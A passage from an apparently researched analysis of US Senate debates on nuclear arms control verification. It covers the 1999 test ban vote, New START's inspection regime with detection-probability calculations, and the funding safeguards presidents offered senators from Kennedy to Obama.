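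Opponents ranked their objections differently. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, put verification first when he defended the result. Warner listed it first among three objections but spent longer on the stockpile. Robert Smith of New Hampshire, who had recently left the Republican Party, called the treaty unverifiable in the Congressional Record of 12 October 1999 but said that the safety and reliability of the arsenal was his "most serious concern". John Vessey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent Warner a long letter against the treaty without discussing whether the United States could catch cheating.

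Even if the monitoring system could have detected every test anywhere in the world, Smith, Vessey and the six secretaries would have opposed the treaty, because the United States would still have been unable to test. If they had trusted the stewardship programme completely, they would have lost their main objection and worried less about a few small foreign tests. Smith feared that other countries would test in secret while American weapons grew old, so that "they gain on us". That danger came from the United States giving up its own tests, and weak verification made it worse.

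After the vote, some commentators suggested renegotiating the treaty to last for a fixed period and permit low-yield explosions. This would have dealt with much of both objections, since the tests hardest to detect would have become legal and American laboratories could have carried them out too. But it would also have given up the complete ban that more than 150 countries had signed.

### Twelve days in October

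Jesse Helms, by then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had refused for two years to hold hearings on the test ban treaty. He wanted the committee to first consider changes to the 1972 treaty on missile defences and the Kyoto climate agreement, neither of which Clinton had submitted. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators asked him to reconsider, and in September one of them, Byron Dorgan, threatened to obstruct the Senate's other business until it took up the test ban.

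The Democrats did not know how much lobbying their opponents had done. Jon Kyl later said that by 14 September, 34 senators had agreed to vote no, enough to defeat the treaty. On 29 September Lott offered a vote within about a week. Two days later the Democrats accepted a slightly longer timetable, with debate starting on 8 October and a vote possible from 12 October. They feared that if they refused, the treaty would not come up again until at least 2001. Each party's leader could offer only one amendment. The Democrats used theirs for six safeguards, mostly promises to maintain American weapons and monitoring, but there was no time to bargain over conditions that might have won more votes.

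Senate committees held three days of hearings, only one of them in Foreign Relations. In the Congressional Record of 13 October 1999, Lott estimated that the floor debate would total 15 or 16 hours, and said that most treaties got less. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, pointed out that the INF Treaty had received 23 days of hearings and nine days on the floor. Daschle's comparison is fairer because the test ban, unlike most treaties, was not routine.

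Richard Lugar of Indiana, a Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee and a leading supporter of arms control, announced on 7 October that he would vote no. He said in a press release that the Senate had to make "hard judgments about the likely outcomes of treaties", and that his own judgment was against this one. An opponent's article in the Congressional Record said Lugar considered the treaty incompatible with American security needs and bad for arms control. Lugar also complained that the Senate had squeezed months of work into a few days and that many senators knew little about the treaty. But he objected to the treaty itself as well as the timetable, so a longer debate probably would not have won him over.

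By then both parties' leaders knew the treaty would lose, and many senators wanted to avoid a vote. At the hearing printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000), Helms said that for the vote to be called off, Clinton had to withdraw the treaty in writing and promise that the Senate would not consider it again during his presidency. Clinton asked for a postponement in writing on 11 October but would not make the promise. He thought events might force him to seek a vote in 2000, and that he would have trouble explaining such a promise to allies. Republicans did not want him to use the treaty against them in an election year.

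On 12 October, 62 senators, including Lugar and Warner, wrote to the Senate's leaders in favour of delaying the vote. At least 17 must have been Republicans. Daschle offered not to seek a vote before 2001 except in "extraordinary circumstances", and Lott tentatively agreed. But the Senate had set the timetable by unanimous consent, so any one senator could block a change. Helms, Kyl, Smith and two others told Lott that they would object. Smith said on the floor that a postponement would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty, and that there was "no conservative victory in that".

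The Senate had one other way to avoid voting on the treaty. It had interrupted the debate to deal with a farm spending bill, and on 13 October Lott needed a simple majority to return to the treaty. Five Republican defections would have stopped him. The motion passed by 55 to 45, with every Democrat opposed and every Republican in favour, including those who had asked for delay and the four who supported the treaty.

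In the final vote, 44 Democrats and four Republicans (Specter, John Chafee, James Jeffords and Gordon Smith) voted for the treaty. Robert Byrd, a Democrat, answered "present", which left 99 senators voting. Supporters needed 66 votes and were 18 short. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* noted that the Senate had not defeated a security treaty since the Treaty of Versailles, nearly 80 years earlier.

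Delaying the vote would have spared Clinton the defeat, but it probably would not have produced 18 more votes while he was president. Concerns about verification could have accounted for some of the shortfall, particularly among senators who had only a few days to study the subject, but they are unlikely to have accounted for most of it.

### What happened afterwards

The monitoring system had an early trial in October 2006, when North Korea tested a bomb that the United States estimated at less than a kiloton. The system was still incomplete, but stations as far away as South America recorded the explosion. Analysts narrowed its location to an area well under the 1,000 square kilometres that inspectors would have been allowed to search. Two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected traces of xenon, and analysts used wind records to show that it could have come from the test. Critics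 correctly replied that North Korea had not tried to hide the test. The detection supported the Academy's low threshold for detecting open tests, but it was not evidence about muffled ones.

The Academy had concluded in 2002 that the United States would lose very little of the treaty's benefit even if others cheated as much as they could without being caught. It thought a world with no test ban, in which more countries might develop sophisticated weapons, would be considerably more dangerous. Robert Monroe, a former head of the Defense Nuclear Agency, objected that researchers doing public studies learn a lot about detection but almost nothing about evasion, because evaders work in secret. His objection is a good reason to be cautious about the Academy's figures, but it does not show that evasion is ahead of detection.

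So far, the stockpile has held up better than the treaty's opponents feared. By 2008 the government had completed 12 annual assessments, and each found the weapons safe and reliable without testing. But the former secretaries had warned of a decline over decades, and some critics still doubted that the assessments meant much without tests.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 188 countries had signed the treaty by September 2026 and 179 had ratified it. It is not in force because all 44 countries on a list of states with nuclear technology must ratify it first. Eight of them have not (the United States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea), and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, which he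 accused of testing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reported that Russia and China denied the accusation. As of September 2026, the United States had not resumed testing.

The monitoring stations operate without the treaty, and the United States receives their data although it never ratified the treaty. But it has no right to request an inspection, which Warner dismissed in 1999 as nearly worthless. Kimball argues that inspections would help with cases such as a suspicious event at China's test site in 2020, for which the seismic data are inconclusive. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in October, in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to mutual visits to nuclear sites.

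## How did New START pass with fewer inspections than the treaty it replaced?

The 1991 START Treaty expired on 5 December 2009, and American inspectors lost the right to visit Russian nuclear bases. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed its replacement, New START, in Prague the following April. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Its opponents in the Senate thought lower limits required more inspections, but the treaty allowed only 18 a year, ten fewer than START. Supporters could answer that it still allowed ten inspections a year to count warheads, as many as START had, and that rejecting it would leave the United States with no inspectors in Russia.

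### What the treaty dropped and what it added

These were the main changes, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) and speeches on the Senate floor.

| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | 28, for about 70 sites in four countries | 18, for 35 sites in Russia |
| Inspections a year that count warheads | 10 | 10 |
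| Warheads that count towards the limit | A fixed number for each type of missile | The actual number on each missile |
| Telemetry from missile tests | Exchange of nearly all of it | Exchange up to five times a year, if both sides agree |
| Production of mobile missiles | Permanent inspectors at the Votkinsk factory | 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves the factory |
| Unique identifiers | On road-mobile missiles | On all missiles and heavy bombers |
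| Destruction of weapons | Inspectors watch it | Inspectors see the results |

Under START, every deployed SS-24 missile counted as ten warheads, whatever it was carrying. Inspectors had only to confirm that a missile did not exceed its assigned number. Under New START, the Russians had to tell visiting inspectors how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted. (Each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, because neither country kept its bombers loaded.)

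New START dropped most of the telemetry exchange mainly because it counted warheads in a new way. Dianne Feinstein (2010), in *New START Treaty*, explained that START's negotiators had needed the data to work out how many warheads a missile could carry, but that this capacity no longer affected the count. A broader exchange might also have forced the Defense Department to share data on its missile defence interceptors. James Woolsey, a former Director of Central Intelligence whom opponents quoted in the Congressional Record (2010), objected that Russia could now encrypt its test data and hide new capabilities. He was right that the United States would learn less about Russian missiles, even if it could check the treaty's limits without the data. The United States probably lost more than Russia, because Russia was testing several new missiles and the United States was less likely to test any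 in the coming decade.

American inspectors had watched missiles leave the factory at Votkinsk for more than 20 years. Russia had long made clear that it would not let them stay after START expired, since its own inspectors had no similar factory in the United States to watch. Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration insisted. Supporters said that 48 hours' notice of each departure would let American satellites watch it, and that New START had no separate limit on mobile missiles to check. Woolsey replied that the inspectors had helped the United States keep track of new mobile missiles.

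The end of permanent monitoring at Russia's Votkinsk missile plant was probably the most serious loss. New START instead required Russia to give notice before a missile left the plant, which helped only if Russia complied. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee accepted that the United States would still find it difficult to know how many spare mobile missiles Russia had. START had capped those spares and New START did not, so Russia could declare as many as it liked and keep them for a breakout, meaning a rapid deployment beyond the treaty's limits.

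The identifiers improved verification. Russia had to report most movements and changes of status within five days, and inspectors could check a missile's serial number against the list for its base. Richard Perle, a former Reagan official, objected that the treaty's verification rules would give little or no help at places Russia did not declare. He was right, and the same had been true of the INF Treaty's inspections. But inspectors who came across an unlisted missile in a silo or submarine would now have reason to suspect a violation, as they already would have with an unlisted road-mobile missile.

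The fall from 28 inspections to 18 was smaller than it looked. New START provided for ten "Type One" inspections of working missile, submarine and bomber bases, and eight "Type Two" inspections of places such as storage sites, test ranges and former bases. Each Type One inspection combined two that START had counted separately, one to check the base's inventory and one to count the warheads on a missile. The 18 inspections would therefore have counted as 28 under START, although Russia would face fewer surprise visits. James Miller, a Defense Department official, also said that the number of inspections per site had improved from 0.4 a year to about 0.5.

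Under START, inspectors had sometimes spent weeks watching Russia destroy weapons. Under New START, they would look at the remains afterwards, which saved money and time. Oklahoma Republican James Inhofe (2010) feared in *Amendment No. 4833* that Russia would show inspectors the same debris more than once. The treaty required Russia to leave the remains in view of satellites for up to 60 days, which would have made this harder but not impossible.

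### Two senators and one secret estimate

In June 2010, the intelligence agencies finished drafting their estimate of how well they could monitor the treaty. The Senate Intelligence Committee held a hearing on it in July and sent the agencies more than 70 written questions. In *New START Treaty*, Christopher Bond (2010), the committee's Republican vice-chairman, spoke against the treaty on 18 November. Feinstein, the Democratic chairman, urged the Senate on 15 December to approve it, arguing that the agencies could monitor it effectively, that it would improve American intelligence, and that rejecting it would harm the United States.

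| Question | Bond | Feinstein |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agencies monitor the treaty? | They cannot reliably verify the limit of 1,550 warheads | Yes, effectively |
| Would they know more with it than without it? | Yes in general, but perhaps not much more in some important respects | Yes, clearly |
| What if the Senate rejects it? | The United States should seek a better treaty | The United States loses the inspections and some Russian cooperation |

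Bond and Feinstein disagreed less about the evidence than their conclusions suggest. Bond mainly asked whether the intelligence agencies could confirm compliance with one particular limit, while Feinstein defended the monitoring system as a whole and compared it with having no treaty. Even the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which supported the treaty, wrote that it would "still be difficult to determine with certainty" how many warheads Russia had deployed. In 1992, Robert Gates, then Director of Central Intelligence, had told senators that his agencies would have the same difficulty under START. It mattered less then because START limited the number of warheads assigned to missiles, not the number actually on them.

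By 2010 Gates was defense secretary and supported New START. He wrote to the committee that he and the military chiefs did not think Russia could achieve "militarily significant cheating or breakout". American submarines at sea would survive an attack however many extra warheads Russia had, and the United States could quickly load more warheads on its own missiles. The committee judged the treaty by Paul Nitze's 1988 definition of effective verification, which requires only timely detection of militarily significant violations.

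Bond asked what the treaty was worth if no amount of Russian cheating would matter. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American strategic forces, told the committee that without the treaty, planners would have to estimate the size of Russian forces from less information and might build too much or too little. Bond thought a modest agreement to exchange information could provide the same benefit without any cuts to American forces. But the Bush administration had already suggested something similar, with voluntary exchanges of data and visits. Russia wanted a binding treaty, and talks in 2007 and 2008 ended without agreement.

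Bond also described how Russia could legally prepare a breakout. It could test a missile with six warheads, deploy it with one and store the other five nearby. More inspections would not have stopped this, because the treaty allowed it. The best protection was that the United States could do the same on a larger scale, since it planned to deploy many missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry.

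### How much ten inspections can find

Bond argued that ten inspections a year would sample only 2 to 3 per cent of the Russian force. Since any missile could carry any number of warheads, he did not think inspectors could establish whether the total was below 1,550. The Federation of American Scientists' *Responding to Senator Bond on New START* replied that he had misunderstood the purpose of the inspections. Russia had to declare how many warheads it had and where. Inspectors checked whether those declarations were true, so they did not need to estimate the total from ten missiles.

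If a share f of the missiles carry more warheads than Russia has declared, an inspector who picks one at random has a probability of 1 − f of missing the violation. The chance that n inspections all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false declaration is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10 per cent of the missiles are in violation, each inspection has a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that ten inspections all find nothing is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so they have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

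| Share of missiles in violation | Chance of detection, 10 inspections | Chance of detection, 30 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 18 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 65 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 89 per cent | over 99 per cent |

For a given number of inspections, the proportion of the force that inspectors see hardly affects their chance of finding a violation. Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on Foreign Relations, expected Russia to have about 350 deployed missiles within seven years. If 35 of those were in violation, ten inspections would have a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one. The chance would be 65 per cent if the force were far larger and the same share of it were in violation. Bond was therefore wrong to put so much weight on inspectors seeing only 2 to 3 per cent of the force.

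His case would have been stronger if he had focused on small violations. If seven of the 350 missiles each carried five undeclared warheads, Russia would have 35 more than it admitted. A year's inspections would have only an 18 per cent chance of finding any of them. After seven years and 70 inspections, the chance would be 76 per cent. The Federation of American Scientists predicted near certainty of catching "even small violations" by the time the limits took effect, seven years into the treaty. That prediction is right for violations on 10 per cent of the missiles but too optimistic for violations on 2 per cent. But 35 warheads are only about 2 per cent of the treaty's limit, and it is hard to see what Russia would have gained from them.

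The formula assumes that inspectors choose missiles at random, but they chose a base first and then one missile there. By Inhofe's count, Russia had 15 bases for land-based missiles and submarines. If Russia had put all its illegal missiles at one base and inspectors had picked bases at random, ten visits would have missed that base about half the time. Inspectors could have improved their odds by visiting a different base each time.

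Inspectors could also miss illegal missiles that were away from the base when they arrived, since mobile missiles go on patrol and submarines go to sea. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee thought it impractical for Russia to keep the same ones away permanently, because they need regular maintenance. Inspectors could use the identifiers to notice which missiles were always missing. Once inspectors named a base, Russia had an hour to stop moving missiles out of it.

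Inspectors must also be able to count the warheads on a missile. Under START, the Russians had covered the warheads on some missiles in ways that made this difficult, and the two sides had not settled all their disputes about the covers when the treaty expired. New START let inspectors examine and measure hard covers before their first use. It also let them use radiation detectors to check Russian claims that an object was not a warhead.

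Bond had a stronger argument about what a discovery would prove. If Russia declared 1,500 warheads and inspectors found four on a missile listed with three, the true total might be 1,501, still under the legal limit of 1,550. Under START, putting more warheads on a missile than its assigned number was itself a violation. The committee conceded that one wrong entry would be poor evidence of systematic cheating, and that cheating could be hard to prove even after several. The formula therefore gives the chance of finding grounds for suspicion. The United States would need further inspections or other intelligence to show that Russia had exceeded the limit.

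Bond also preferred START's fixed numbers because checking them required little Russian cooperation. Satellites could count launchers, and analysts could multiply by the number of warheads assigned to each. The Federation of American Scientists answered that this total, though precise, might differ from the real number of warheads by a third. Bond was willing to accept that inaccuracy because he did not trust Russia to cooperate with inspectors. His preference was reasonable given the disputes over covers, but it was an argument for a different kind of limit as much as for better verification.

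### The vote on more inspections

Inhofe proposed to triple both kinds of inspection, to 30 Type One and 24 Type Two a year. He divided 600 inspections by 15 years to say that START had averaged 40 a year. The 600 probably included visits outside START's annual quota of 28, such as those to watch weapons being destroyed. His main argument was that each hidden weapon matters more when both sides have fewer weapons. He quoted Harold Brown, who had made the same point about START in 1991 and had earlier defended "adequate" verification of SALT II.

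John Kerry, the Democratic chairman of Foreign Relations, replied that Russia would demand equal rights at American bases. Each of the eight bases would have to stop moving missiles or bombers from 24 hours before an inspection until it ended. Inhofe was happy to accept this because, he said, the Russians "cheat and we don't."

In the first year, his amendment would have raised the chance of detecting violations on 10 per cent of Russian missiles from 65 to 96 per cent. The formula also weakens Miller's argument about the ratio of inspections to sites. If the number of warhead counts matters and the proportion of the force counted hardly does, having fewer sites is no reason to do fewer counts. But START had also allowed ten counts a year, so New START was no weaker in this respect.

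Kerry's better objection was that Inhofe wanted to change the treaty's text, which required Russian agreement. Kerry warned that the United States could go without any verification for a year or two, or longer. If Russia had agreed after two years, the original and stricter treaties would each have provided a total of 30 Type One inspections by the end of the third year, and the stricter one would have provided many more after that. If Russia had refused, there would have been no Type One inspections. A senator's choice therefore depended largely on whether Russia would agree, which no one in the Senate could know.

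On 20 December, senators discussed the classified evidence in a closed session. They then rejected the amendment by 64 votes to 33, according to the State Department's *Senate defeats Inhofe START amendment 64-33* (2010).

By then the United States had gone 380 days without inspectors in Russia, as Lugar reminded his colleagues in the Congressional Record. This put the critics at a disadvantage because they were comparing New START with START, which senators could not vote to bring back and neither government had proposed extending. Senators also had to find the limits acceptable, and Chilton and seven former commanders of American nuclear forces assured them that the remaining forces would be strong enough.

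Supporters also accused their opponents of a double standard, because the Senate had approved the Moscow Treaty 95 to 0 even though that treaty had no inspections of its own. Bond answered that START's inspections were still under way when the Senate approved the Moscow Treaty, and that the United States had already decided to make the cuts it required. His second point was good, but his first was weaker, because senators had known that START would expire three years before the Moscow Treaty's limits took effect. Donald Rumsfeld had assured them that they had "plenty of time" to decide what would follow.

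The Foreign Relations Committee approved New START by 14 votes to 4 in September. In November Senator Jon Kyl, who had helped defeat the test ban in 1999, said he did not think the Senate could finish work on New START that year. Arms Control Today quoted him blaming unresolved issues, including the modernization of American nuclear weapons. The administration promised more money for modernization, and the Senate attached conditions, one of which required the president to certify every year that monitoring was effective.

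The Senate consented on 22 December by 71 votes to 26. Congressional Digest's *Senate Ratifies New START Treaty* (2010) counted 13 Republicans in favour. The Washington Times (2010) noted that no ratified arms control pact of this kind had received fewer "yes" votes. The Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) lists three senators, including Bond, as not voting. Since only 29 senators voted against the treaty or did not vote, at least four of the 33 who had wanted more inspections must have voted for it without them.

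## What did senators obtain in return for accepting imperfect verification?

By the time the Senate approved New START, the Obama administration had promised about $85 billion for nuclear weapons laboratories and factories. Presidents had made such promises, known as treaty safeguards, since 1963, when Kennedy needed votes for the Limited Test Ban Treaty. That treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

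Some safeguards, such as funding for satellites, make cheating easier to detect. Others prepare the United States to respond, so that a violation does less harm even if nobody notices it at first. Many have nothing to do with cheating, since a senator may want a new missile even if he is certain that Moscow will keep its word.

### Kennedy's eight assurances

General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in August 1963 that the Chiefs supported the test ban only with "adequate safeguards". Time magazine listed four: an aggressive programme of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing promptly if the Soviet Union broke the ban, and better detection of secret atmospheric tests. Henry Jackson, who had hinted that he might vote no, wanted the details in writing, and the Armed Services Committee adopted his resolution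 requiring the Chiefs to specify what each safeguard would involve.

The Senate's Democratic and Republican leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, then suggested that the president make a statement of his own. Kennedy (1963) gave eight assurances in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. He covered all four of the Chiefs' points and promised to act if anyone used Cuba to get round the treaty. The other three were that the treaty did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war, that the United States still did not recognise East Germany, and that work on peaceful nuclear explosions would continue.

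Kennedy gave no figure for the cost. The government largely kept his main promises. It launched its first satellites for detecting nuclear explosions in space that October, although it had begun the project before the treaty. It also continued testing underground until 1992. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, with Jackson in favour. That was 14 votes more than the treaty needed, and open opposition from the Joint Chiefs might well have eliminated that margin.

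### How a faster response makes up for slower detection

Suppose a secret weapons programme would become dangerous after 36 months, and the United States would need 30 months to offset it. American monitors would have to discover it within the first six months. If they have a 10 per cent chance of noticing it each month, and each month's chance is independent, the probability that they find it in time is:

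1 − 0.9⁶ = 47 per cent

Now suppose the United States has kept its laboratories and production lines ready and could respond in 12 months. The monitors would have 24 months to find the programme, and the probability becomes:

1 − 0.9²⁴ = 92 per cent

The sensors are the same in both cases. Better sensors alone would have to raise the monthly chance of detection from 10 to about 34 per cent to achieve the same improvement. A senator who thinks monitoring is too weak can therefore reasonably accept a promise of readiness instead of better monitoring.

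This works only if somebody eventually notices the violation and the president acts on it. During the SALT II debate, Gordon Humphrey doubted that a president would act. Kennedy's earlier promise to keep the right to resume atmospheric tests "forthwith" was partly an answer to that kind of doubt. Some preparations, such as the missile submarines that Robert Gates cited in defence of New START, reduce the harm from a violation even if nobody ever notices it.

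At the INF hearings, senators also discussed how to respond to cheating. Caspar Weinberger, who had recently stepped down as defense secretary and supported the treaty, agreed with Jesse Helms that the United States needed specific plans for responding to Soviet violations. His comments appear in a news report in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), a file of hearing material. The file also contains a speech in which Paul Nitze pointed out that NATO would keep about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe after the treaty. Those warheads would have limited the value of any SS-20s the Soviets hid, even without a new commitment.

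### Carter's missile

The senators whose votes Carter needed for SALT II mostly wanted new weapons and a larger defence budget. In May 1979, *SALT II Can It End the Arms Race?* (Fromm, 1979) reported that some wanted an "ironclad" commitment to a mobile land-based missile, which would cost $20 billion to $30 billion. The missile became the MX.

These demands had little to do with cheating. SALT II would have let the Soviet Union keep 820 land-based missiles with multiple warheads, including 308 SS-18s with up to ten warheads each. If the other 512 carried six each, the Soviets could legally have aimed about 6,150 warheads at 1,054 American missile silos, or nearly six per silo. Even perfect verification would not have reduced this threat, because the treaty allowed it.

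The MX might even have made verification harder. The Air Force wanted to move each missile around a cluster of shelters so that the Soviets would not know which shelter to attack. Moscow objected that this would violate the treaty's verification rules. The objection had some merit, because the plan depended on hiding missiles that the Soviets were supposed to be able to count. American planners proposed to open the shelter roofs from time to time so that Soviet satellites could count the missiles.

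The senators got most of what they had asked for. Carter approved development of the MX missile in June 1979, days before he signed the treaty, and in September he chose a plan for 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters. On 12 December he announced defence increases of roughly the 4 to 5 per cent a year that Sam Nunn had demanded. Nunn's group of senators still had concerns six days later, so the increases had not yet won their votes. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the Senate never voted on the treaty. Reagan abandoned the shelters in 1981 and eventually put 50 MX missiles in existing silos, while defence spending rose faster than Carter had planned.

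### Boren's satellites

David Boren's 1988 demand for better satellites was much more closely related to verification. His committee recommended additional intelligence capabilities for the 1990s, mainly because Reagan was also negotiating START, which would be harder to monitor.

*NRO START/INF Collection Initiatives* (1988), a partly declassified memo from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, shows that the request reached the president. The memo, dated 5 May and written after a meeting with Reagan, reviewed several satellite options in response to the committee's recommendations. Censors removed the details of the meeting. Boren spoke publicly about the satellites the next day, and on 9 May he reported progress on them, according to the Los Angeles Times.

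The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later described the agreement to fund better technical collection as one of its most important budgetary achievements. The budget was secret, so the public could not tell how much the promise cost or whether the government fully kept it. The promise probably won few votes, because the INF Treaty had far more than it needed. But the administration wanted the treaty approved before the Moscow summit, so Boren could get something in return for not delaying it.

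In 1990 Boren settled for a letter from Brent Scowcroft about security in Nevada. His committee also worried that officials might later bargain away important monitoring rights in the joint commission that would run the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, so it recommended a condition requiring the Senate's consent to any such change. A later administration would find that condition harder to ignore than a letter.

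### Clinton's six safeguards

In August 1995 Clinton made six safeguards a condition of American participation in a complete test ban. The Democrats attached them to the resolution of ratification in 1999. The wording here condenses the Arms Control Association's text.

| Safeguard | Promise | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Maintain the stockpile with experiments instead of nuclear tests | Keep American weapons reliable |
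| B | Keep modern laboratories and attract scientists | Keep American weapons reliable, and be able to respond |
| C | Stay able to resume nuclear testing | Respond if the treaty ends |
| D | Continue research on monitoring | Detect cheating |
| E | Improve intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes | Detect cheating |
| F | Be prepared to withdraw if a critical American weapon can no longer be certified without tests | Limit the harm from an unreliable stockpile |

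The directors of the weapons laboratories said they supported the treaty only if the government fully funded the stewardship programme in Safeguard A and the Senate adopted all six safeguards. The Senate rejected the treaty even with the safeguards attached.

The safeguards had little bargaining value by then. Clinton had announced them four years earlier, so they offered undecided Republicans nothing new. The stewardship programme was already running, and a senator could vote against the treaty and expect its funding to continue, as it did. Safeguards A and F were meant to answer the strongest objection, that American weapons would become unreliable. But James Schlesinger doubted that stewardship could replace testing, and Safeguard F depended on a future president being willing to leave the treaty. Research on monitoring also did little to reassure senators worried about tests too small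 for any sensor to detect.

### The New START bargain

The Obama administration had to offer new spending on the nuclear weapons complex. Its first ten-year plan, in May 2010, came to about $80 billion. Jon Kyl, who led the Republican negotiations over the money, said this was not enough, and in November the administration raised the total to about $85 billion. Not all of this was a concession, because the complex was already receiving about $6.4 billion a year, which would have come to $64 billion over ten years without a treaty.

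Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, bargained over the wording of the resolution as well as the money. The committee strengthened the resolution's language on modernization and missile defence, and Corker voted for the treaty in committee and on the floor. He later said the treaty could just as well have been named after those two subjects. One condition required the president to certify that he intended to seek full funding for two new buildings, including a uranium processing facility planned for Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The state's other senator also voted for the treaty.

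The resolution, printed in the Congressional Record, stated the Senate's view that the United States was committed to funding at least the levels in the ten-year plan, but it did not require Congress to provide the money. If Congress provided less, the president had 60 days to report how he would make up the shortfall and whether the United States should remain in the treaty, but he did not have to withdraw.

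The condition on monitoring came closest to addressing verification. Before the treaty took effect, and every year afterwards, the president had to certify that American national technical means, together with the treaty's inspections and other measures, were sufficient for "effective monitoring of Russian compliance" and for timely warning if Russia was preparing to break out of the limits. After the first certification, he also had to send a yearly report on how satellites and other systems would be used, with a long-term plan for maintaining them. The resolution called an inability to monitor Russia a threat to national security, but it did not specify what should happen if a president could not certify.

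Paula DeSutter, who had run the State Department's verification bureau under George W. Bush, told The Washington Times (2010) that 18 inspections a year would not "fill the gap" left by inadequate satellites and other national technical means. The certification did not fund any satellites, and it came from an administration that wanted the treaty. But senators could compare the annual plan with the intelligence budget, which made it harder for a president to let monitoring decline unnoticed.

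Other conditions concerned responses to cheating. If Russian violations threatened American security, the president had to consult the Senate, seek a high-level meeting with Russia and report on how the United States would repair the damage. If he concluded that Russia intended to break out, he had to tell the relevant committees at once so that they could consider withdrawal. The ten-year plan also helped somewhat, because working factories would let the United States build or refurbish warheads sooner, but this wasn't its main purpose. Ageing weapons would have needed the same factories even if Russia complied perfectly.

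The missile defence language responded to Russia's warning that it might leave the treaty if American defences grew too strong, and had almost nothing to do with cheating. The Senate made the president tell Moscow that the United States would keep improving its defences and did not regard this as grounds for withdrawal. In the same condition, the Senate conceded that the United States could not take away Russia's right to withdraw. Johnny Isakson, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, said in the Congressional Record that the amendments had "buttoned down" missile defence and modernization. Mark Kirk of Illinois still voted no, because he feared that the United States would hold back defences against Iran to keep Russia in the treaty. Russia's record, however, suggested that it might not carry out its threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms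 Reductions* notes that Russia had threatened to leave START in the 1990s, but stayed in 2002 when the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences.

The promises were only partly kept. Obama made the first monitoring certification in February 2011, just before the treaty took effect. Congress soon provided less for the weapons complex than he requested, and in 2012 the administration postponed the second of the two new buildings, a plutonium facility at Los Alamos, for at least five years. The facility was later cancelled. Spending later rose, and over the decade the complex received roughly what Obama had promised, though partly under a different president and for different projects. Spring (2011) was therefore right to warn, in the Heritage Foundation paper *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, that the programme's success was "far from guaranteed".

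### Why Kyl took the money and voted no

Kyl wanted the weapons complex rebuilt with or without a treaty. The treaty gave him leverage, because the administration needed nine Republican votes if all 100 senators voted, and many Republicans looked to him for advice. As long as he might vote yes, the administration had a reason to keep improving its offer.

However, the administration could not make the money depend on Kyl's vote. New laboratories would be just as useful to a senator who had opposed the treaty, and other Republicans were relying on the same promise of funding. Two days before the vote, Obama repeated that promise in a letter to senior members of the Senate Appropriations Committee, including the Republicans Lamar Alexander and Thad Cochran, who both voted for the treaty. If he had then cut the programme to punish Kyl, he would have broken his word to them.

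Kyl had other objections that money could not resolve. He disliked the treaty's language linking offensive weapons to missile defence, and he opposed holding the vote in the short session after the November elections. He also could not be sure of the money, since a president can promise only to request it. He could therefore take the deal and still vote no without being inconsistent. The administration had overestimated how much it could gain by satisfying him, but the offer still helped with other Republicans.

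### Do safeguards cancel the benefits of a treaty?

Critics of safeguards argue that presidents win support for arms control by promising more arms. For example, the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, argues that the 1963 treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The treaty permitted these tests, but Kennedy's promise to pursue them "vigorously" made it politically harder for a later president to slow down. The group also regards the end of American and Soviet atmospheric testing as a major public health success. With the safeguards, the treaty kept that benefit but lost much of what people who wanted to slow the arms race had hoped for.

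SALT II shows how expensive these concessions could be. Harold Brown estimated that without the treaty the United States would need to spend an extra $30 billion on strategic forces over ten years. If Carter backed the MX only to win ratification, the missile's cost of $20 billion to $30 billion would have used up most or all of that saving. If he would have built it anyway, the treaty would still have saved money. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because the Soviet threat to American silos did not depend on the treaty.

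The criticism applies mainly to promises of new weapons. Boren's satellites did not undermine the INF Treaty's ban on missiles, and they made the next treaty easier to monitor. Readiness to respond is a harder case, because the United States could use the same factories to respond to a Russian breakout or to carry out its own. But the New START package preserved the treaty's central benefit, the limit of 1,550 warheads.

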